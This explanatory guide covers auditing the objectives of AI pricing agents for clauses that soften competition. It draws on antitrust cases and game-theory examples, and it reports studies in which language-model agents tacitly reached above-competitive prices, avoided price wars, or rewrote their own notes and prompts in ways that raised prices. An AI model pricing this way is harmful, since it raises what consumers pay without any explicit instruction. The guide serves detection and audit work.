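# Auditing the Objectives of AI Agents for Terms That Soften Competition

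## How a harmless-looking instruction can raise prices

A pricing agent is software that sets a firm's prices without a person approving each one. An online shop might instruct its agent to "always beat the cheapest rival by 1%". This can raise prices, even though it sounds to a shopper like a promise of low ones, because a rival that expects the agent to beat every price cut within minutes has little to gain from cutting.

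Antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, has dealt with terms like this for decades. The law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but a seller's promise to match any lower offer, or to give each customer the best terms it gives anyone, can keep prices high without any agreement. Firms now write similar terms into the software that sets their prices. An agent's objective is everything that determines what it pursues: its reward function (the score it learns to increase), written prompt, rules, limits and default settings. A clause is one term of the objective that the firm can remove or change without altering the rest. A softening clause makes the agents' prices higher than they would be without it, whether or not anyone intended this.

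Auditors can seldom tell whether a clause softens competition just by reading it, because that depends on how the firms' prices affect each other. An example with a very small market is enough to show this.

### A market with two agents

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's price noticeably affects the others' sales. Hay (2006) remarks in *Horizontal Agreements*, a survey of American price-fixing law, that even a formal cartel would probably not work for long among a hundred sellers of similar size. With only two or three sellers, a firm cannot work out its best price without estimating what the others will charge.

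Take two firms, each with its own agent, selling similar but not identical products that cost 10 a unit to make. Firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = 100 - 2p_i + p_j$$

units, where $p_i$ is its own price and $p_j$ the rival's. A firm that raises its price by 1 loses two units of sales, and the rival picks up one of them. Profit is $(p_i - 10)(100 - 2p_i + p_j)$. The best response is the price that makes this profit as large as possible given what the rival charges, and setting the derivative to zero gives

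$$p_i = 30 + p_j/4.$$

A firm's best response to a rival's price of 55 is to charge 43.75. The rival's best response to 43.75 is 40.94, the reply to that is 40.23, and the prices settle at 40. When both firms charge 40, neither can gain by changing its price alone, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Each firm then sells 60 units and earns 1,800.

The competitive price in this market is therefore 40. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also uses "competitive" for prices at or near the Nash equilibrium. Such a price can be well above cost. Here it is four times the unit cost, because the products differ and some customers would rather pay more than switch. In standard theory, price competition between even two firms drives the price down to cost when their products are identical.

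If one owner buys both firms and charges the same price $p$ for both products, the owner earns $2(p - 10)(100 - p)$. This is largest at $p = 55$, the joint-profit price, where each product sells 45 units and earns a profit of 2,025. Each firm collects 15 more than before on each of the 45 units it still sells, or 675 in total, but loses the 450 it used to earn on the 15 units it no longer sells. Each firm therefore gains 225, and their combined gain is small compared with what buyers lose.

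The markup index places any price between these two benchmarks:

$$\text{markup index} = \frac{p - 40}{55 - 40}.$$

It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the joint-profit price; a price of 46 scores 0.4. For a market with other numbers, demand $q_i = A - Bp_i + Cp_j$ and unit cost $c$ give a competitive price of $(A + Bc)/(2B - C)$ and a joint-profit price of $A/(2(B - C)) + c/2$. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, use this demand with a cost of zero. (Their printed formula for the competitive price has a stray 2 in the numerator.)

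When one firm raises its price by 4, its rival's best response is to raise its own by 1, because the rival gains customers and a price increase earns more when it applies to more customers. Prices are strategic complements here, meaning that an increase by one firm gives the other a reason to increase too. This is why a clause in one firm's agent can affect the whole market. Suppose a clause holds one agent's price at 44. The other's best response then rises from 40 to 41. The firm with the clause earns 1,802 and its rival 1,922, both more than the 1,800 each earned before, even though only one firm added a clause.

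That works only if the rival can count on the 44. A manager who promised to hold it might give in by the afternoon, but software follows its rule until somebody updates it. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), by Lamba and Zhuk, models this kind of commitment. Algorithms reset prices more often than sellers replace their algorithms, so choosing an algorithm temporarily commits a seller to a way of pricing, and in the model the market settles above the competitive price.

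If the two firms instead chose how much to produce and let prices adjust, the best response would be $q_i = 67.5 - q_j/4$. Each firm would produce less when its rival produced more, which makes quantities strategic substitutes. In the Cournot equilibrium, each firm makes 54 units and the price is 46. An agent that holds back output gives its rival a reason to expand, which undoes part of the effect on price. When firms set prices that are strategic complements, an agent that avoids cutting its price gives its rival a reason to do the same. Most pricing agents face strategic complements, as do those in the well-known simulations. Cho and Williams put strategic complements first among the features those simulations share.

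### Agreement, retaliation and changed incentives

Both firms earn more when both charge 55 than when both charge 40, but each can gain by undercutting the other. If its rival stays at 55, an agent that cuts its price to 43.75 raises its profit from 2,025 to 2,278. The high price can last only if something removes or outweighs that gain.

The most familiar way for competitors to raise prices is to agree on them, and software can carry out such an agreement as well as people can. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts the *Topkins* case, in which sellers of posters on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and then wrote code to make their pricing software charge those prices. American law treats price fixing among competitors as illegal in itself, with few exceptions, so the main question in court is whether there was an agreement. An auditor who examines the clauses in an agent's objective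 has little to add to such a case.

Sellers can collude tacitly without an agreement, as long as they expect retaliation. Hay gives the example of two petrol stations facing each other across a road, with no others for miles. Both owners charge 1 dollar and know that together they would earn the most at 2 dollars. If one owner raises the price to 2 dollars, that owner can quickly see whether the other follows, and go back down before losing many customers. The other owner knows that keeping the low price would therefore bring only a brief rush of business before both stations were back at 1 dollar. So the second owner follows, and the price stays at 2 dollars although the two have never spoken.

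The same arithmetic applies to the two agents. A firm whose agent cuts its price from 55 to 43.75 gains 253 once. If the rival responds by dropping to 40 permanently, the firm that cut earns 225 less in every later period than it would have at 55. Whether this threat deters the cut depends on how soon the rival responds and how much weight the firm gives to later profit. The critical discount factor is the smallest weight at which the threat is enough. Many economists use the word "collusion" only for this pattern of reward and punishment, not for high prices alone.

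In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on language models set prices in a simulated oligopoly, and found prices well above the competitive level. To see why, they reset a run to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from other runs that recommended avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices, though not that it was the only one.

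Changing firms' incentives can keep prices high without any threat of future retaliation. *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (Salop, 1982) gives an example. Two firms earn 100 each if both charge a high price and 70 each if both charge a low one. If only one firm undercuts, it earns 140 and the other loses 10. Undercutting is profitable, so the high price does not last. Now suppose each firm signs a contract with an outsider that requires it to pay 50 whenever it charges less than the high price and its rival does not match the cut. Undercutting alone now earns 90. Since this is less than 100, each firm's best response to the high price is now to charge it too, even if they compete for only one period.

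In the two-agent market a penalty of 300 does the job. Let an agent lose 300 points of reward whenever it charges less than 55 and also less than its rival:

| Agent's own price | Profit, rival at 40 | Profit, rival at 55 | Reward with the penalty, rival at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,800 | 2,250 | 1,950 |
| 43.75 | 1,772 | 2,278 | 1,978 |
| 55 | 1,350 | 2,025 | 2,025 |

The firms Salop describes need a contract that a court will enforce to make the penalty for cutting prices credible. An agent needs only a line in its reward function, which a well-meaning developer might add under the name "do not start price wars". The agent then behaves as if it would have to pay the penalty, even though no money changes hands.

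The penalty does not guarantee a price of 55, however. With the rival at 40, staying at 40 is still the best response, and every common price between 40 and 55 is now an equilibrium too. One agent has to raise its price first and earn 1,350 until the other follows, but the clause makes following worthwhile. The algebra does not determine which of these prices two learning agents would reach, which is one reason to run experiments on clauses.

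Softening clauses either change the incentive to cut prices directly, as this penalty does, or make tacit collusion easier to sustain, for instance by making retaliation faster or more certain. The two effects often occur together. A rule that responds immediately to every rival's price cut threatens retaliation and also lowers what the rival can earn from a cut today. Farrell (2023), in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, describes the mechanism they share, which is that expecting rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own weakens the incentive to cut.

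Agreements can change incentives as well. *The Three Types of Collusion* (Lande and Marvel, 2000) describes cases in which competitors agreed on the rules of competition but still set their prices separately. In one case, car dealers in Detroit agreed to restrict their evening and weekend hours, which made it harder to shop around. Prices ended up higher, even though no dealer had promised to charge a particular price.

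Agents can also arrive at high prices without any of these causes, by learning badly. Cho and Williams model two firms that care only about current profit and estimate from past data how the rival's price moves with their own. Random shocks move the two prices independently, but occasionally the shocks line up for a while, and each firm's estimates then suggest that the rival follows its increases. Both firms raise their prices, the data seem to confirm the estimates, and prices climb close to the level that would maximise their joint profit before chance brings them back down. *Learning to Charge More* finds a more lasting version with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score for each price and increasingly chooses the one with the highest score. With positive probability, the firms settle permanently on a high price without communicating or being instructed to collude.

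A high price is therefore poor evidence that any particular clause raised it. Auditors can instead run a paired test, comparing prices in the same market with and without the clause while keeping everything else equal. If two agents settle at 43 without the clause and at 49 with it, the clause has raised the markup index from 0.2 to 0.6, and the initial 0.2 has some other cause.

### Where the idea of a facilitating practice comes from

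The petrol stations' customers pay as much as they would under a cartel, but there is no agreement to prohibit, and it makes little sense to order a firm not to match a rival's higher price. In the 1970s and 1980s, American enforcers looked for something more specific to object to. Antitrust writers came to call it a facilitating practice, meaning conduct or a contract term that makes high prices easier to reach or keep but is not itself a price agreement.

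According to Hay, the first such case to attract wide attention concerned General Electric and Westinghouse, makers of large turbine generators. After about three years of price cutting, General Electric announced in May 1963 that it would stick to published prices. It simplified its price book so that anyone could work out its bids, and it promised that if it gave one customer a discount, it would refund the same discount to everyone who had paid list price in the previous six months. This promise made discounts expensive for General Electric, and Westinghouse could see that. Westinghouse adopted the same policy in 1964, and for at least several years the two quoted identical prices without discounts. Nobody found evidence that they had discussed it. The companies settled, and according to the Department of Justice's summary, the modified court order barred price protection and the publication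 of "price-signalling" information.

The Federal Trade Commission then used the idea in a case against the producers of lead additives for petrol, *Ethyl*, and lost on appeal in 1984. Much of the economics grew out of that dispute. Hay, who had written on oligopoly and antitrust in 1982, was the Commission's expert witness. Salop had worked on the case at the Commission and called the two firms in his examples Ethyl and DuPont. He distinguished practices that spread information, so that firms notice a price cut sooner, from those that change how much a firm gains from a cut, which he called incentive management. He also observed that a practice has the same economic effect whether or not firms adopt it believing that it will steady prices, which is why the definition of a softening clause leaves out intent.

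*Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion* (Cooper, 1986) studies promises to refund customers if the price later falls. These promises are similar to most-favoured-nation clauses, which guarantee a buyer terms as good as anyone else's. In the model, such a promise lets both firms charge more, and at least one firm offers it in equilibrium, even if the other does not. Competition therefore may not eliminate such terms.

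Holt and Scheffman (1985), in *The Effects of Advance Notice and Best-Price Policies*, studied how much prices could rise when contracts promise each buyer the seller's best price and let the seller either match a rival's lower offer or release the buyer. In their model, list prices could stay above the competitive level but not above the Cournot price, which is 46 in the two-agent market, well below 55. Their model assumes that firms sell identical products, so this limit may not apply to the two-agent market. It also leaves out any efficiencies the contracts might bring.

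### What an agent's objective looks like

Real objectives are mostly plain. A firm with the two-agent market's costs might give its agent these five lines, which are invented but ordinary:

- Maximise profit over the next quarter.
- Always beat the cheapest rival by 1%.
- Never sell below 12.
- Charge the same price on our own site and on every marketplace.
- Check rivals' prices every ten minutes.

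Each line is a clause. The floor of 12 is probably harmless here because it would never take effect at prices near 40. The other clauses need testing, including the sampling interval, which determines how quickly the agent responds to a rival's price cut even though it looks like a technical setting.

Language models have made such objectives easier to write and harder to recognize. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. In the researchers' own experiments, the prompt asked in plain language for long-term profit. It did not mention retaliation or price wars, and the agents had no information that the competitor was a machine. The researchers also compared two prompts that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit,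 and the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to what a single owner of both firms would have earned.

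## Collecting the whole objective and marking the clauses to test

In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the two prompts differed by only a few lines, a small part of what each agent received. In every period the agent also got its unit cost, a warning against prices above a certain ceiling, up to 100 periods of market history, notes it had written to itself, and instructions for its reply. A firm's written pricing policy might mention only the goal, so an auditor starts by collecting everything that can affect the price and then marks the clauses worth testing.

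### What to collect

Auditors need the prompt exactly as the model receives it, after the software has filled in every template, because even a price ceiling can matter. The ceiling in those experiments was 2.34 times the joint-profit price, which would be about 129 in the two-agent market. A ceiling of 55, close to the joint-profit price itself, would appear to protect customers but could also give both agents the same target.

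Reward code can contain terms that the stated policy leaves out. Even if the policy is "maximise profit", a developer who dislikes frequent price changes might subtract a few points from the reward for each one, and the agent may then be slower to follow a rival's price cut.

Hard limits and the starting price are often in a settings file. In the two-agent market, the starting price matters once both objectives contain the 300-point penalty for undercutting a rival below 55. Without the penalty, two agents that keep choosing best responses reach 40 wherever they begin. With it, they stay at 40 if they start there, but they also stay at 50 if they start at 50, because cutting to 42.50, the most profitable response, would add 112.50 to an agent's profit but incur the 300-point penalty. A starting price of 50 is therefore harmless without the penalty but raises the final price by 10 with it,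 so an auditor has to collect the whole objective before judging any part of it.

Firms that buy pricing software also take on the vendor's defaults. In its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, the US government alleged that built-in "guardrails" overrode the pricing model in ways that tended to push rents up. The proposed settlement would require each landlord to set any limits on price changes individually and to apply the same limits to increases and decreases, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). It is hard to tell from the name of such a feature what data it uses. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that a "sold-out" guardrail would have to rely only on the property's own information.

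Data feeds affect what the words in a prompt mean. For example, "the cheapest rival" is a different firm if the feed leaves out discount sellers. Rivals' information can also reach an agent through training, which the Department of Justice treats separately from live use. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data when its software recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. An auditor who inspects only the live feed would miss what the model learned from rivals' data in training.

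Agents built on language models often keep notes, because the model retains nothing between calls. The notes become part of the next prompt, so an agent can add clauses to its own objective. Fish and colleagues split their agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, most of them about avoiding one. Planting a single such sentence was enough to raise an agent's prices.

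A firm may also let another program rewrite the prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model revise the instructions shared by two pricing agents. By the second revision, the instructions included advice to raise prices when competitors' prices drifted upward. Auditors need every version of such a prompt and the rewriting program's instructions.

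For each clause, the auditor should record where it is, who can change it, and whether the firm can switch it off without changing anything else, as a paired test requires. Training data, for example, can't be switched off, so testing its effect means training a second model without it.

### Four questions to ask of each clause

The auditor then reads each clause and asks four questions:

- Rival: does the clause mention a rival's price, profit or share?
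- Tie: does it tie one price to another?
- Reward: does it reward anything but the firm's own profit?
- Reaction: does it change how soon or how hard the agent reacts?

A yes means the clause needs a test, and many such clauses will turn out to be harmless. "Always beat the cheapest rival by 1%" is a matching rule (an instruction to equal or beat a rival's price), and it gets a yes for rival, tie and reaction. "Charge the same price on our own site and on every marketplace" is a parity clause, which promises one customer or outlet terms no worse than another's. It mentions no rival, but it ties prices together, so a discount on one marketplace costs the firm money on all of them. A bonus for units sold gets a yes for reward, though it may well lower prices.

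Planning horizons belong under reaction, because an agent that maximises profit over a quarter has more to lose from retaliation than one that maximises today's profit. Price limits also belong there if prices can reach them. For example, a floor of 44 stops an agent from following a rival down to 40.

### Contracts that reference rivals

The rival question comes from antitrust. *Contracts that Reference Rivals* (Scott-Morton, 2012) uses its title as a name for contracts whose terms depend on information from outside the deal between buyer and seller. One example is a discount for buyers who get at least 90% of their supplies from the seller offering it. The price in that contract depends on how much the buyer purchases from other sellers.

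Scott-Morton's quick test for whether a contract refers to rivals is whether the buyer or seller needs to know the details of a rival's contract to work out the final terms. Auditors can apply this test to an AI agent by cutting off its access to all information about rivals. If the agent can no longer carry out a clause, the clause refers to rivals.

Contracts like these can do harm by keeping efficient newcomers out of a market or by softening price competition among the firms already in it. Scott-Morton notes that a snapshot of the market can typically show the softening, whereas exclusion happens over time as the newcomer fails to grow. A paired test with a fixed set of firms can therefore detect softening but will usually miss exclusion.

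A clause can also depend on rivals without mentioning them. An ordinary quantity discount works much like the 90% discount if the seller sets the threshold close to a particular buyer's total needs. The clause "never sell below 44" depends on a rival if somebody copied the 44 from that rival's price list. Checking where every number in an objective came from can help uncover such clauses.

Many harmless terms also refer to rivals. Jacobson and Weick (2012) point out in *Contracts That Reference Rivals As an Antitrust Category* that even buying a car usually means not buying one from another dealer for at least a year or two. The lawyers, who disclosed that they represented American Express in some matters, also argue that the category mixes contracts with very different effects. A most-favoured-nation clause can take away a seller's reason to offer discounts, whereas Pepsi and Coca-Cola have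 to offer large discounts to compete for a supermarket's best display in a holiday week.

Scott-Morton agrees that no simple rule separates good contracts from bad ones, but advises managers to consider avoiding these contracts unless they have a compelling business reason. Jacobson and Weick want courts to look at each type of contract separately. An auditor can be as suspicious as Scott-Morton, because marking a clause only leads to a test.

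A bigger problem is that the rival question can lead an auditor to the wrong clause. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, and the one that mentioned a competitor, in a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices. The other prompt mentioned no rival and warned against actions that undermine profitability, yet prices in its 21 runs sometimes rose even above the joint-profit price. The reminder added no new information, since agents with the other prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price sells more.

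None of the four questions would have picked out the warning about profitability. They help auditors decide what to test first, but when testing language models, auditors should also run paired tests on general wording.

### Describing the market

How much a clause matters can depend heavily on the market, so auditors should record how many rivals the agent has, whether they use the same vendor or model, who can see whose prices, and how often prices change. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied several of these conditions in a simulated market, using agents built on the open language model DeepSeek-R1. Except where noted in the table, the agents were alike and aimed for long-run profit.

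| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| Two, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two, with language models of different sizes | 21% |
| One language model and one Q-learning agent | 2% to 8% |

In the two-agent market, a 22% rise would take the price from 40 to 48.80, a markup index of 0.59. Prices ended up higher with three sellers than with two, although they took longer to get there. Differences in model size didn't prevent this kind of pricing either, as the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent kept prices near the competitive level. However, Fish and colleagues report that their results hold when firms use different pricing agents, so auditors should not rely on mixing agents alone.

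A shared vendor can align prices in ways that are hard to see from outside. When a property has less than two years of its own history, RealPage's software can use data from another property to fill in what's missing. If two competing landlords got the same substitute data, their prices could move together. The Department of Justice explains that the settlement prohibits using the same substitute data for properties with different owners in the same area.

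How often prices can change determines how long a price cut stays profitable. If the rival can change its price only every tenth period, the 253 an agent gains by cutting its price from 55 to 43.75 can grow to as much as 2,530.

### Markets with only one possible outcome

In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) ask when a game has only one outcome even if the players hand their decisions to an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel. The intermediary can choose any combination of actions, or draw one at random, as long as every player prefers taking part to leaving. A weak intermediary cannot punish a player who leaves, so the others carry on as planned. The outcomes it can sustain are called coarse correlated equilibria. A strong intermediary can have all the other players punish the one who leaves.

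With a weak intermediary, a single inequality settles the matter. For any pair of prices, compare each firm's profit with what it would earn by switching to 40 on its own, and add up the two differences. If the sum $\Phi$ is negative for every pair except 40 and 40, no other outcome can survive. In the two-agent market, with $\pi_i$ for firm $i$'s profit and prices between 10 and 55,

$$\Phi = [\pi_1(p_1,p_2)-\pi_1(40,p_2)]+[\pi_2(p_1,p_2)-\pi_2(p_1,40)]$$

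$$= -\left[(p_1-40)^2+(p_2-40)^2+(p_1-p_2)^2\right].$$

This is negative unless both prices are 40, because at any other prices a weak intermediary proposes, at least one firm would earn more by leaving. At 55 and 55, for example, it is −450, because each firm would earn 225 more by leaving and charging 40.

The result also covers agents that learn without regret, meaning that in the long run they do at least as well as any one fixed price would have done. Their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which here contains only prices of 40 and 40. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that the inequality also holds in some other familiar settings, including contests in which two firms compete for a fixed prize, provided the contest has an equilibrium where each firm's effort is its only best response.

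Agents that can retaliate have many more possible outcomes. A strong intermediary can sustain any outcome that gives each firm at least what it could secure against a hostile rival. If the rival charges 10, a firm does best by charging 32.50, which earns it 1,012.50. Each firm earns 2,025 when they all charge 55, so a strong intermediary can keep them at that price. A market fails this stricter test whenever all the firms could earn more together than they do under competition, which is true of almost every oligopoly.

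Repeated play corresponds to the case of a strong intermediary, so the inequality is little reassurance about agents that set prices every day and see each other's prices. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg cite earlier work showing that repeated play can come closer to the weak case when players observe each other poorly.

The markets that need little auditing are therefore those that satisfy the inequality and give agents little chance to retaliate, for instance because they compete only once. Even there, the auditor has to recalculate the inequality using the payoffs in the agents' objectives. With the 300-point penalty, an agent that leaves 55 for 40 gets 1,950, less than the 2,025 it gets by staying. $\Phi$ at 55 and 55 then rises from −450 to 150, and 40 is no longer the only possible outcome.

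A market with only one outcome can still have high prices. If a clause holds one agent's price at 44, the only outcome is prices of 44 and 41. The auditor can find this effect with algebra, without a long experiment.

### Sorting the clauses

The table below applies the four questions to a dozen clauses. Three of them get no clear yes but still need a check.

| Sample clause | Family | Yes for | Test it needs |
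|---|---|---|---|
| Always beat the cheapest rival by 1% | Matching rule | Rival, tie, reaction | Paired test with a rival that tries price cuts |
| Match any lower price a customer shows us | Matching rule | Rival, tie, reaction | Paired test with few and with many customers who ask |
| Charge the same price on our own site and every marketplace | Parity clause | Tie | Paired test with outlets that charge different commissions |
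| Refund recent buyers if the price falls | Parity clause | Tie | Paired test over many periods, with refunds counted as a cost |
| Add a bonus for market share | Reward | Rival, reward | Algebra for the new equilibrium, then a paired test |
| Lose 300 points for undercutting a rival below 55 | Reward | Rival, reward, reaction | The inequality, then paired tests from several starting prices |
| Maximise profit over the next quarter | Patience | Reaction | Same market with shorter and longer horizons |
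| Check rivals' prices every ten minutes | Speed | Rival, reaction | Same market with several checking intervals |
| Cut prices by at most 2% a day, raise them by up to 10% | Speed | Reaction | Paired test against equal limits |
| Never sell below 12 | Limit | None, unless prices reach it | Search of the price records for days at the limit |
| Start at 50 | Starting price | None | Several starting prices, with all other clauses in place |
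| Do not undermine profitability | General wording | None | Paired test on the language model the firm uses |

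## Rules that match or beat a rival's price

Shops used matching rules long before they had pricing software. Under a price-matching guarantee, a customer who finds the same product cheaper elsewhere pays the lower price.

### Why undercutting stops paying

Suppose both firms in the two-agent market offer the guarantee and it applies automatically, so all customers pay the lower of the two list prices. If both firms list 55, each earns 2,025.

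Without guarantees, a firm that cut its price to 43.75 would sell 67.5 units and earn 2,278. With guarantees, the rival's customers also pay 43.75, so they have no reason to switch. The firm sells only 56.25 units and earns 1,898, less than it earned before the cut.

If $m$ is the lower of the two list prices, each firm earns $(m-10)(100-m)$, which rises until $m$ reaches 55. If a firm's rival lists 50, the firm can lower $m$ by listing less, which reduces its profit, but it can't raise $m$ by listing more. It has no reason to move away from 50. The same is true of every common list price from 10 to 55, so all of them are equilibria. Above 55, either firm would gain by cutting its list price to 55.

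Of these prices, 55 is weakly dominant, meaning that listing it is never worse for the firm than listing any other price and is sometimes better. If the rival lists less than 55, customers pay the rival's price anyway, so listing 55 does no harm. If the rival lists 55 or more, listing 55 earns the firm the most it can get. This is only a weak reason to expect firms to list 55, since a firm whose rival lists 40 also loses nothing by staying at 40.

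This works only if both firms offer the guarantee. If only firm 2 offers it, firm 1 can't win customers by undercutting, but firm 2 can, and it would want to whenever firm 1 charges more than 40. The only equilibrium price is again 40.

### The same rule inside an agent

An agent that must always match its rival's price cannot undercut it, so the rival can raise both firms' prices by itself. If agent 2 always charges what agent 1 charges, agent 1 earns $(p-10)(100-p)$ at a price of $p$. Once agent 1 has learned this, it maximises its own firm's profit by setting a price of 55, and both firms earn 2,025.

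Whether agent 1 learns this depends on when it measures the results of a price change. Suppose both agents charge 40 and agent 1 tries 44. Until agent 2 reacts, firm 1's profit falls from 1,800 to a rate of 1,768 per period. After agent 2 matches the new price, the rate rises to 1,904. Agent 1 would reject the new price if it measured only the first few minutes, but might keep it if it measured the whole day.

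Say agent 1 resets its price once a day to maximise that day's profit, and agent 2 matches the new price some time later. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the day that remains after agent 2 has matched, with sales spread evenly over the day. Agent 1 stops changing its price when

$$(1-\alpha)(120-3p)+\alpha(110-2p)=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{120-10\alpha}{3-\alpha}.$$

A faster match produces a higher price. If agent 2 takes the whole day to react, the price stays at 40. It settles at 46 if agent 2 reacts after twelve hours, at 50 after six hours, and at 55 if the reaction is instant.

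The rule "Always beat the cheapest rival by 1%" has nearly the same effect as matching. Suppose agent 2 follows this rule and charges $0.99p_1$. Agent 1 then earns $(p_1-10)(100-1.01p_1)$, which is largest at $p_1 = 54.50$, so agent 2 charges 53.96. Agent 1's firm earns 2,000, and agent 2's firm, which has the aggressive-sounding rule, earns 2,048.

If agent 1 instead treats its rival's price as fixed, it keeps choosing $30+p_2/4$ while agent 2 keeps charging 1% less than agent 1. Agent 1's price settles at 39.87 and agent 2's at 39.47. Buyers do slightly better than under ordinary competition.

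| Agent 2's rule | What agent 1 expects | Agent 1's price | Agent 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Agent 2's price stays put | 40 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Match | Agent 2 follows | 55 | 55 | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| Beat by 1% | Agent 2's price stays put | 39.87 | 39.47 | 1,784 | 1,796 |
| Beat by 1% | Agent 2 follows | 54.50 | 53.96 | 2,000 | 2,048 |
| Beat by 8% | Agent 2 follows | 51.30 | 47.19 | 1,842 | 2,117 |

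If agent 1 has learned the reaction, firm 2 does best with a margin of about 8%. Both prices are still well above 40 at that margin, so a large promised discount is not evidence that a beating rule is harmless.

If both agents follow the 1% rule, they undercut each other until they reach the lowest price their settings allow. Starting from 40, they reach a floor of 12 after 120 cuts, and each firm then earns 176.

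These rules can also make prices keep rising. One bookseller on Amazon set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round of updates multiplied the price by about 1.27, and a book about flies reached nearly 24 million dollars. An auditor who knows both multipliers can spot this in advance, because prices rise if the product of the two is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

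### Fast agents and slow rivals

The bookseller example comes from *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019), which also measured how quickly real retailers react. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at the five largest American online retailers in that category over about 18 months. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sundays.

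When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next 72 hours. The fastest retailer was also the cheapest. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than it did, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

Brown and MacKay explain this pattern with a model in which the faster firm always plays its best response and the slower firm knows it will. If agent 2 is the faster one in the two-agent market, its best response rises with agent 1's price, so agent 1 loses less by charging more. Agent 1 settles at 42.14 and agent 2 at 40.54. Firm 1 earns 1,808 and firm 2 earns 1,865.

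When one firm is faster than the other, prices rise a little even without a matching rule, but a matching rule raises them far more. The slow firm has little reason to catch up, because if both firms were equally fast and set their prices without a matching rule, they would again charge 40 and earn 1,800.

The researchers fitted a version of this model to the five retailers and compared it with a simulated market in which all the firms set prices simultaneously. They estimated that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. The estimate depends on the model being right, and it covers a single product category.

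Their more worrying result is that when two fast agents both use formulas based on the other's price, simple linear formulas can hold prices at the level that maximizes joint profit, without any threat to start a price war. For instance, if each agent in the two-agent market charges 12.5 plus three quarters of its rival's price, both formulas hold only when both prices are 50, and each firm earns 2,000. A firm facing a rival with this formula earns $(p-10)(112.5-1.25p)$, which is largest at 50, so neither firm can gain by replacing its own formula.

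Other formulas support other prices, including low ones, but Brown and MacKay expect high prices because low prices require an agent that cuts its price when its rival raises its own. That makes little sense when prices are strategic complements. When they simulated firms experimenting with linear formulas, prices tended to end up above the competitive level.

Brown and MacKay's later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), considers a fast firm that also sticks to its rule for a long time. The rule sets a target price for the slow rival. The fast firm keeps its own price high while the rival charges that price, and immediately switches to its best response if the rival charges anything else. The rival cares only about current profit, so the usual threat to future profits can't influence it.

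In the two-agent market, the fast agent would charge 53.43 and set its rival a target of 57.81, which is above the joint-profit price. The rival would earn 1,808 at that target and couldn't earn more at any other price. The fast firm would earn 2,213, more than the 2,025 it would get if both firms charged 55. In the paper's numerical example, the fast firm's profit is 61% higher than under ordinary competition, and buyers do worse than they would under a cartel.

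If the fast agent instead matches any deviation instantly, the only outcome is the joint-profit price. Matching is therefore not always the most profitable rule for the fast firm, but it raises prices to 55 in the two-agent market without anyone having to calculate a target price.

The slow firm doesn't need to understand any of this. Brown and MacKay also simulated a slow firm that saw only its own prices and profits, and kept moving its price in whichever direction had raised its profit. Its fast rival charged a fixed proportion of the slow firm's price. When the rival reacted instantly, the slow firm learned to charge 1.73, in a market where the competitive price was 1 and the price that maximized joint profit was 2. In one run where the rival reacted somewhat more slowly, prices settled after about 20 periods.

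"Always beat the cheapest rival by 1%" is a proportional rule of this kind. An agent that knows nothing about its competitor could therefore raise its price towards 54.50 by trial and error, provided each trial lasts long enough to include the competitor's reaction.

### Objections to the theory

The theory assumes that customers get the lower price without any effort. Hviid and Shaffer (1999), in *Hassle costs*, show how much its result depends on this assumption. Suppose both firms list 55 and claiming a match costs a customer 1 in time and trouble. If firm 1 cuts its price to 54.50, firm 2's customers would spend 1 to save 0.50, so none of them claims. The cut works as it would without guarantees, and firm 1 earns 2,047 instead of 2,025. Small cuts like this are profitable at every common price above 40, so competition brings the price back down to 40.

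Hviid and Shaffer find that when firms are alike, any hassle in claiming a price match, however small, stops guarantees from raising prices. When firms differ, guarantees can raise prices somewhat, but to well below the level that would maximize the firms' joint profit. This objection to the theory is convincing for paper coupons and refund desks, but it hardly applies to an agent that reads a rival's website and changes its own price for everyone, because no customer has to claim anything.

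Even where customers have to claim the lower price, the objection assumes that firms set prices simultaneously. *Price-Matching Guarantees of Price Leaders* (Trost, 2016) shows that when one firm sets its price first and the other follows, guarantees can raise prices despite hassle costs, as long as those costs are below a threshold. An agent that checks its rivals' prices and then responds is closer to this case.

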